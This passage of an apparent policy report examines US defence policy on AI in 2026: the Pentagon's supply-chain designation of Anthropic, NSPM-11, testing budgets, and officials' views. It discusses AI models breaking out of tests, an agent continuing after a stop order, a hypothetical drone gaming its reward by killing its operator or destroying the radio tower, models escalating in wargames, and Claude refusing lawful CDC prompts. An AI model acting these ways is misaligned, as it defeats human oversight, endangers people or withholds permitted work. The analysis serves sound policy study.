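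The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The law that Hegseth cited defines this as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's original instructions for applying this type of law mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. In a four-page memo justifying its use against an American company, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the department would be running a black box under a hostile party's control. He also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology in an operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. Yet on 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very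 close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused the supply chain law. Uncontradicted evidence showed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed Claude model also cannot drift, because it does not change. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin was unconvinced, partly because officials had kept working with the company on its newer model, Mythos.

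The appeals court in Washington took a different view of the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). It also held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic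 PBC v. United States Department of War*).

If unpredictability is enough to exclude a model, the Pentagon has the same reason to exclude the models it bought instead. The judges' remarks make more sense as an argument about an opaque product from a supplier the Pentagon distrusts, because a buyer who can't inspect a product has to rely more on the seller.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by late November, so the designation under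 the 2018 law still stood despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### A supplier's power over a model

A supplier might control a military model through the contract, a technical connection or training. Anthropic's two limits were only contractual, and Lin found no evidence of a technical connection. The company could not enforce the limits or see how the department was using Claude.

Training is harder to dismiss, because whatever a company teaches a model before delivery stays in it afterwards, including a tendency to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. So even if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's clause, Claude might still have declined some lawful orders. The department can test a model for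 such refusals, but it will find only those its testers think to provoke.

Keeping the supplier out also leaves it less able to detect or stop harmful activity. In the commercial version of Claude, safeguards can detect such activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves noticed the breakouts of summer 2026. If a model broke out on a classified network, the Pentagon or its contractors would have to notice, and Anthropic could not shut the model down for them.

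### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, while both lawsuits were under way. Its policy has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to AI and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where security or the mission requires it.
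- **Assurance:** their systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and no company or adversary may be able to disable, degrade or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Accountability:** they must not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for this.

The third pillar's rule about companies is plainly a response to the Anthropic dispute. The rule is sensible for a system that soldiers' lives depend on. The government would want it even if it trusted every supplier, because a hacker could also use a company's remote off switch. But the rule makes the government solely responsible for having its own off switch.

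The White House defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including those outside its intended operating conditions. Both definitions could also apply to a radar or a truck. The other two qualities, controllability and steerability, are more specific to AI. Steerability is the more unusual of the two because it concerns a system's internal behaviour. A tester could use it to justify checking whether a model that behaves well in tests has learned aims it would pursue elsewhere.

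Steerability means that people can shape the system to pursue "a given set of objectives". A model with its own aims fails this standard, but so does a model that refuses a lawful order because its developers trained it to. After the dispute with Anthropic, officials may think first of refusals. If so, they could make a model more steerable by removing its refusals without learning whether it has hidden aims.

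The memorandum's treatment of incidents is weaker. It defines "AI incident response" but not an AI incident, and no order in the public text uses the term, though the classified annex may. If a model broke out of a test and copied files from another agency, the definition would cover it because data had spilled, regardless of why the model did it. The agent that keeps ordering fuel is a harder case because it depends on what counts as performance. A lawyer could argue that since the policy requires systems to be controllable, one that continues after a stop order isn't performing as required. But the person on duty may think the system is running normally and not report it. Adding "resistance to correction" to the definition would make it clear that such cases are covered.

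Several of the memorandum's orders on testing and research could still help against rogue behaviour:

| Order | Who must carry it out | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September 2026 |
| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director | 3 September 2026 |
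| Joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices | Intelligence director, secretary of war and NSA director | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of war, through the NSA director, and intelligence director | 3 October 2026 |
| Research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | All agencies in national security | None |

The memorandum comes closest to funding work on rogue behaviour in its research order, which tells agencies to prioritise this research but specifies no amount and requires the work to serve "mission requirements". The test range also depends on funding from Congress. The joint strategy is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which are the traditional goals of computer security. A team pursuing these goals would think mainly about hackers, although a rogue agent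 could act without compromising any of the three, at least at first.

NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That memorandum set up frameworks for AI governance and international partnerships, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policies. It also told the government's AI Safety Institute to test leading models for several dangerous abilities, including carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously. This came closer to naming rogue behaviour than anything in the public text of NSPM-11. The rescission also removed a safeguard on nuclear weapons.

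### Critics and defenders of the 2026 policy

The administration argues that Biden's rules slowed the military down and left it dependent on single suppliers. According to the White House fact sheet, the old memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The argument about suppliers is stronger. A force that has several models can take a misbehaving one out of service without stopping work, so the policy also offers some protection against rogue behaviour. That protection is limited because companies train their models in similar ways, so the replacement may have the same fault.

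Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, described the memorandum as a meaningful step towards modernising defence and intelligence institutions (*White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). But the privacy group EPIC objected that it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). EPIC's objection would apply even if every model obeyed its orders perfectly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The administration and its critics could both accept that description, because they disagree mainly about whether the shift is wise.

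Defenders of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic stress that a military must be able to rely on its tools. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid a company that makes army boots, for example, from using Claude to write its advertisements, as Hegseth's original announcement did.

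Punishing Anthropic could also make it harder to learn about faults in other companies' models. One of Anthropic's two limits rested on a technical judgement that Claude was not reliable enough for a particular use, and a military should want to hear such judgements from the people who know a model best. NSPM-11 now requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) stresses this requirement to clients. A company could still report worrying test results without restricting how its model is used, and it should be safe in doing so, but executives who remember Anthropic's treatment in February 2026 may choose to share less.

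When models did break out that summer, the government responded mostly outside this framework. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with the companies on safety measures that it kept secret, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". An executive order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September. The vice president, JD Vance, presented them as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Informal cooperation is fast, and the companies know far more about the breakouts than any official does. But it leaves unclear which office would be in charge if the next breakout happened on a military network.

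### The committee on artificial general intelligence

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to think further ahead. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its subject is AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the members include the second-highest officers of the armed services. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must:

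1. write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems and reducing their risks;
2. forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, such as frontier models and agents;
3. assess what America's adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI;
4. analyse how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect future commanders;
5. develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, with ethical, policy and technical guardrails;
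6. study the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

As part of the fifth task, the committee must consider how advanced AI would affect people's ability to overrule it by technical, policy or other means. This is the clearest reference to the problem in any of these rules, but the committee only has to assess how commanders would keep this ability. Nobody has to build an override or show that one works. The committee's guardrails need to preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The section never mentions loss of control. A policy control, such as a standing order to obey humans, would be no use against a system that had stopped following orders. Still, the first and fifth tasks give the committee ample authority to study rogue behaviour.

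It is unclear whether the committee exists. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met, and no report of a meeting seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the plans, though he suggested topics about competition with China. The law requires a meeting every three months but provides no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee's busy members will delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who may write an acceptable report and leave the difficult disagreements for later. The report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. A House amendment filed in June 2026 would have added an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the department's AI programme (House Rules Committee,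 2026).

The same act requires a standard method for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses. The method is due in June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. Companies will probably have replaced today's models several times by then. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. For example, an agent that forty specialists used to break into foreign networks could go unassessed.

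## What defence officials say and what they pay for

American defence officials have answered questions about the Terminator films since at least 2016, when AI became the centre of the Pentagon's strategy for outmatching Russia and China. Their answers range from changing the subject to giving a warning similar to Hawking's.

### Iron Man and the "Terminator conundrum"

In May 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, told a conference that people who heard him talk about AI immediately thought of Skynet. "I think more in terms of Iron Man," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016). Iron Man is a comic-book inventor who flies in an armoured suit with help from JARVIS, a talking computer program. Work wanted machines like JARVIS that would make a person far more capable but leave them "in control in all matters". In another speech that year, he said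 the Pentagon was not seeking to create Skynet, according to a summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*.

With this comparison, Work dismissed the fear of rogue behaviour. He described what he hoped to build but not how anyone would notice if the Pentagon had built something else. Few people accuse the Pentagon of wanting Skynet. In the films, the danger is that a machine the generals built to serve them stops doing so. Iron Man has the same problem in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, which came out the year before Work's speech. He builds an AI to defend the planet, and it tries to exterminate humanity.

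Work was more concrete about automation bias. He doubted that "the commander who listens to the machine all the time" would be the best one, and he wanted the military to teach young officers never to assume that the computer is right. Horowitz has similar worries about senior leaders today. Work announced no course or budget for this training, but a staff college could start it next term.

General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-highest officer in the armed forces, took the films more seriously. In January 2016 he spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, about what he called the "terminator conundrum", the problem of a machine that can kill and has an intelligence of its own. According to the transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (Brookings Institution, 2016), he asked how people would know "what's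 in the vehicle's mind", if anyone could build a vehicle with a mind, and how they could be certain what it would do.

The moderator pointed out that a sea mine already attacks by itself. Selva replied that such weapons are "robotic, but not intelligent". Engineers program the mine with the sound that should set it off, then test it until they know exactly how it will behave. A weapon that learns would work out for itself what an enemy looks like. Selva was willing to let a weapon do this and even identify a target, as long as a human then decided whether to attack.

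Selva restated the danger in the films as a reliability problem, since testers can't fully predict what a machine that has learned its own rules will do. This is more useful than Work's answer because it applies both to a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank and to one with hidden aims. His remedy suits the first case better, because a person who looks at the picture may notice the bus, but a weapon that resisted correction might not wait for the person's answer.

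Selva also wanted a public debate before anyone built such weapons. "Where do we want to cross that line, and who crosses that first?" he asked, according to Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016). That August he told an audience at CSIS that the American military would not cross a "fairly bright line" by building tools that absolve humans of the decision to use violence. In the same speech, Garamone (2016) reported for the Pentagon's news service, Selva expressed fear that another country or a group might break a future treaty and build "something like a Terminator" with no conscience. His bright line was stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which has never banned weapons that choose their own targets.

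He gave his strongest warning to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 18 July 2017. He predicted a "raucous debate" in the department about taking humans out of lethal decisions and said he opposed doing so, because he feared the world might then face "a set of robots that we do not know how to control". He thought this was "way off in the future" but needed attention "right now".

This is the closest any of these officials has come to naming rogue behaviour, although a robot that nobody knows how to control could also be merely unreliable. Selva did not assign the problem to an office or ask for money to work on it. The only practical work he mentioned was studying such robots for vulnerabilities that the United States could exploit in its own defence. That would help against an enemy's robots, and perhaps against America's own if they went wrong.

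Other officials thought Selva's position would be hard to keep in a war. Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* (2017) reports his testimony alongside Frank Kendall's doubts. Kendall, who had run the Pentagon's weapons buying, argued that an enemy willing to let AI make lethal decisions might gain a huge advantage over a force that waited for people to decide. Selva told the senators that the speed of AI was "very compelling". He worried less about machines than about giving up a moral rule, and the pressure to give it up has grown since.

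### Officials on speed in 2026

By March 2026 the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, was making an argument much like Kendall's. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that press coverage of the department's dispute with Anthropic had centred on mass surveillance and what he called "autonomous weapons Skynet scary world", both of which he considered red herrings.

Michael illustrated his view with emergencies. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base while everyone is asleep, and only an automatic laser could stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. Discussing Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would be partly in orbit, he said it would be impractical to station people in space to spot, target and shoot each missile in time, and that AI might also have to tell warheads from decoys.

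These are good arguments for automatic defences, and navies accepted similar ones for the Phalanx decades ago. But they show only that such weapons are necessary, not that they are safe. If 90 seconds is too short for a person to fire the weapon, it is probably also too short for a person to notice that the software has chosen the wrong object and stop it. Michael, who was giving one side of a bitter quarrel, did say that the department already had many restrictions, policies and safety tests. He therefore dismissed the Skynet story and trusted the ordinary rules for reliable equipment.

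General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said at Vanderbilt University on 23 April that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do". He was answering a question about the future of warfare, and added that the joint force was doing "a lot of thinking" about using autonomy in drones and in command and control. He regretted that Pentagon staff used large language models less than his audience did, and wanted the department to "become early adopters". Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) does not report him discussing or dismissing the danger of losing control of autonomous weapons or language models. He may have discussed it elsewhere, or taken it for granted.

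Selva asked whether the armed forces should cross a line, while Michael and Caine talked about how to adopt the technology. That difference is weak evidence that the Pentagon has stopped worrying, because four men's remarks are a small sample and each man was trying to persuade someone. Work was promoting a strategy that depended on AI, so he had a reason to make AI sound friendly. Michael was defending a negotiating position, Caine wanted a reluctant workforce to use new software, and Selva gave his warning to argue for keeping a particular policy.

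Officials also leave things out. Selva told the senators that he was very careful about discussing autonomy in public because details could expose American tools and the enemy weaknesses they exploit. Public statements might therefore not show whether officials have a good plan for shutting down a rogue system.

### Essays by scholars and officers

Military universities and academies publish essays in which officers and scholars can argue more freely. These essays are personal views and don't commit anyone to a plan, but they show what the people who teach and lead soldiers worry about.

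In April 2026 the Pentagon's National Defense University published *Losing the Loop*, an essay by Annett and Giordano (2026) about how people lose their influence over a machine without giving up their formal authority. In the process they describe, an AI system first finds patterns and makes recommendations, and people actively decide what to do with them. Then it starts to filter and rank the options before anyone sees them, so the person becomes a supervisor with less and less time to think. Later, the important human choices happen when engineers design the system and commanders authorise it. By then it is hard to say who is responsible for what the system does.

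Annett and Giordano are most worried about commanders also using the system to judge its own results. Suppose a program recommends strikes on supply warehouses and then estimates the damage from the same incomplete data. The estimates look good, so the commander trusts the next recommendations more. Each decision now rests partly on the program's earlier output, and nobody has checked whether the warehouses were full. They think such errors can compound quickly and raise the risk of escalation. They recommend continually checking the system against conditions on the ground, which they admit uses up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

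Their argument about automation bias is more detailed than anything the four officials said. But they wrongly state that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. Senator Peters made a similar mistake when he questioned Selva in 2017. If scholars at the Pentagon's own university think the rule is stricter than it is, some commanders probably do too, and they may feel safer than they should.

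In October, the Modern War Institute at West Point published a more personal essay, *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), about a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers when radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

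He nevertheless opposes letting machines make such decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse their sensors. But he argues that a child crouching in a ruined street could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that only a person can judge which. He would welcome software that pointed out contradictions in the reports, and he thinks it might have helped him in 2009.

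An opponent could use the same story against Ramos, because a human with every advantage still got it wrong. Ramos replies that AI cannot close the gap in judgement however much data and computing power it gets. That is a confident prediction, and many such predictions about AI have proved wrong this year. His argument about responsibility is stronger. Someone had to answer for those two wounded men, and a better target recogniser would not have changed that. Like the 2012 and 2023 directives, his essay is about unintended engagements. Neither essay discusses a system that resists correction.

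### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to counter China with large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. According to a commentary in Defense One (2026), it was "limping along" by 2025. Members of Congress criticised its slow progress, and it lacked a permanent place in the department and steady funding. In late 2025 the department dissolved Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026.

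For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress to give the group $54.6 billion, about 240 times the previous year's amount. This appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

That comparison exaggerates the change. An official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates the department's work on uncrewed systems, including purchases, operations, training and upkeep. Some of the money would therefore have been in other budgets before. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said that $53.6 billion was for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics, meaning the supply of forces under attack. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) compares this with the $13.4 billion that the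 department sought for autonomous systems a year earlier. By that measure the request is still four times as large. A further $21 billion is for munitions, defences against drones, and advanced systems such as uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones.

Congress may also provide much less. Only $1 billion of the group's money is in the base budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In April, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called the prospects for such a bill dim. Without the bill, the group would still get over four times its 2026 budget.

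The request shows that the Pentagon takes autonomous weapons seriously, but not whether it takes the risk of losing control of them seriously. Some of the money may well pay for ways to keep the weapons under control. Hurst said that the group was working with companies to test "orchestration tools for autonomy", software that coordinates many machines, and was giving the companies live feedback. Such tests could include whether a swarm stops when an operator orders it to, but officials have disclosed too little about the group's work to tell.

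### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a permanent headquarters for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star officer will lead the command, which is to have "service-like authorities". Earlier in the year, Hegseth had announced a sub-unified command, a less senior organisation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

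The team preparing for the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger, armoured French army. Hegseth expects cheap drones to defeat expensive weapons in the same way. He also ordered new career paths for soldiers who specialise in autonomous systems.

The project's memo of 30 November set a 4 December deadline for guidance to the forces and instructions on those careers. The command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo notes that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

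The department has already approved the command's mission. The mission statement, which Vincent quotes in full, is about working with industry to quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the drones do. It doesn't cover testing, supervising or stopping the drones.

An omission from a single sentence is weak evidence that officials are ignoring a risk. Navies train constantly to fight fires aboard ship, though their mission statements rarely mention them. Hegseth also asked Owen West, the project's chief executive, to concentrate on "strategic risk, resources, and scale", and strategic risk could include losing control.

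The robotics command could fill a gap in the Pentagon's rules, which do not specify who must order every similar weapon out of service when one attacks the wrong target. A single headquarters that knew where all the drones were could do that within minutes. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft of the defence bill would make a robotics command responsible for doctrine and joint training as well as for using the machines, so Congress could require it to write and practise a procedure for withdrawing weapons. The milestones published so far concern people, powers and equipment.

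### Money for testing and control

The Pentagon's April budget request, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), lists research and testing money by item. Several items relate to whether the department can control what it is buying.

| Budget item | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million | $54.6 billion | Drones, autonomy software and related costs |
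| Operational test office | $336.1 million | $112.4 million | Independent oversight of realistic and live-fire tests |
| Test and evaluation science and technology | $1.67 billion | $3.83 billion | Research on testing, with no separate amount for autonomy |
| Central test and evaluation investment | $807.5 million | $1.15 billion | Investment in testing, with no separate amount for autonomy |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | $4.79 billion | $5.04 billion | Advanced research in many fields |
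| Classified programmes | $37.2 billion | $58.7 billion | Not public |

Under the fiscal 2027 budget request, the operational test office would lose two-thirds of its budget. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The office doesn't develop weapons, so it has no reason to hide their faults. It had more money than the drone group in fiscal 2026, but under the 2027 request the drone group would get nearly 500 times as much as the office.

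The cut would reduce the office's main budget line, for operational testing, by a third to $101.4 million. Funding for live-fire testing, which checks things such as whether a vehicle and its crew survive a hit, would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million. A third line, for test activities and analyses, would drop from $76.5 million to nothing. Live-fire tests have little to do with autonomy, so the overall two-thirds cut somewhat overstates the likely harm to autonomous weapons testing.

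Hegseth had already reduced the office's staff. In May 2025 he ordered a reorganisation, saying the office performed "redundant, nonessential" functions and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support for the office within seven days. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by the following January. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173.

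The team that assesses cyber threats has recovered best. It fell from ten posts to five and now has nine, while the land warfare team fell from nineteen to four and has regained only one. Perhaps cyber specialists were easier to justify, but the result fits the Pentagon's rules, which cover hackers more thoroughly than software that fails on its own.

After the cuts, the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and had gone about two months without access to a central store of test data. In August, a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quoted GAO's finding that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The letter also complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports, one of the few regular sources outsiders had on whether American weapons work, had disappeared from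 its website by the end of July.

Autonomous weapons that the Pentagon develops quickly are especially likely to escape this oversight. One fast route, the middle tier of acquisition, skips many of the usual steps. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of the programmes on this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes. GAO also raised concerns that the armed services might be choosing fast routes partly to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

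Hegseth's argument has some force for drones. If a company replaces a drone's software every few weeks, a formal test may finish after the tested version is out of use. Constant trials by the people who fly the drones, with engineers beside them, could catch more faults. But the drone group exists to get drones into service, and officials whose success depends on speed are poorly placed to judge whether to delay. The Senate's framework would make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against enemies who adapt. If Congress passed both the framework and the Pentagon's budget, the office would have more work and its funding would be cut by two-thirds.

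Other testing budgets would grow, as the table shows, and the largest increase alone is many times what the test office would lose. The Pentagon is therefore cutting independent oversight while spending more on research and investment in testing, some of which could well serve autonomous weapons.

Spending on assurance, the research that gives people good reason to trust an AI system, is harder to find. DARPA's research lines have broad names, such as "Warfighting Performance" at $364.1 million and "Advanced Complex Systems" at $540.4 million, and none of the names mentions AI assurance. The army had three research lines for AI and machine learning in fiscal 2026, worth $68.2 million in all, and requested nothing under those headings in fiscal 2027. It may have ended the work or moved it into programmes with other names. The old lines covered AI in general, so it is unclear how much of the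 money went to keeping AI under control.

Budget lines don't reliably show how much a department spends on keeping autonomous systems under human control. If an engineer spends a month making sure that a drone breaks off its attack on command, the cost is counted in the drone's budget, so a department could spend a great deal on control without having a line for it. A large budget line called "AI safety" could also pay mostly for conferences. Classified programmes account for about a sixth of the research request, and any of them might include work on control that the published budget doesn't identify.

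A separate budget line would still be useful evidence, because work inside a drone programme tends to address that drone's faults. Rogue behaviour is a problem of general-purpose models, which many programmes use, and no single programme is required to solve it. Trump's memorandum telling agencies to prioritise research on steerability and controllability came in June, after the April budget request, so the first request that could include a line for that research is the one for fiscal 2028.

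## Experiments and wargames with AI systems

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, appeared to tell a summit in London that the Air Force had seen an AI-controlled drone kill its operator in a simulation. He said the drone had to destroy enemy missile sites, but the operator sometimes told it to leave a site alone. The Irish Times (2023) quoted him as saying that "it got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said that after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

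The War Zone wrote that the anecdote sounded like something from the Terminator films. The Air Force denied the story, and on 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the summit, corrected its report of the talk. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. He said the Air Force had never run such an experiment, "nor would we need to".

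The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has ever behaved this way, but it shows that the officer in charge of testing the Air Force's AI found rogue behaviour plausible enough to warn an audience about. The Pentagon's autonomy directive, reissued four months earlier, does not mention such behaviour.

### Why a drone might attack its operator

Hamilton's drone has a badly designed reward. Suppose a drone earns 10 points in training for each missile site it destroys. A mission has ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them because civilians are nearby. After the drone starts killing the operator, its trainers add a 50-point penalty for doing so.

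| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Original score | Score with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys the operator | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the radio tower | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The penalty removes the drone's incentive to kill the operator, but the drone can still score 100 points by cutting off contact with the operator. The trainers could penalise that too, but the drone might then find another workaround. A fixed penalty may also be too small for a bigger mission. With twenty sites and eight refusals, the drone scores 120 points if it obeys and 150 if it kills the operator, which is 200 points minus the 50-point penalty.

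The trainers could instead give the drone 10 points whenever it obeys a refusal. It would then earn as much by obeying as by destroying every site, and the penalty would leave it clearly worse off if it killed the operator. But the drone might start proposing attacks on barns to earn points for obeying the refusals.

The example also assumes that the drone may attack unless someone stops it, as when a human is on the loop. But according to the society's original summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, a human gave Hamilton's drone the final "go/no go". If the drone can score only after a "go" from this human in the loop, it gains nothing by killing the operator. It might still learn to get approvals by making a bus look like a missile launcher.

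A drone could learn any of these tricks only if its training made them possible. For example, trial and error in a simulator would not teach it to kill its operator unless the simulator included an operator it could kill. A radar-hunting munition like the Harpy doesn't learn by scoring points. Hamilton's example is a sound warning about how to train future weapons, but we can learn very little from it about those in service.

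### The first wargames with language models

Most published experiments on AI and military decisions have used language models, which would normally advise a headquarters rather than fire weapons. By July 2023 the Pentagon was testing five such models as planners in a simulated conflict, and a colonel on the project said the military could deploy one "in the very near term". *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites those tests as a reason for its own.

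Rivera and colleagues built a simulated world of eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model. They prompted each copy to act as a decision-maker for its country, gave it a national history and goals, and told it that its actions would have real-world consequences. Over 14 simulated days, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. They ran the simulation ten times for each model from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

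Each action had a score for how much it escalated the conflict: −2 for a peaceful step, 4 for military posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

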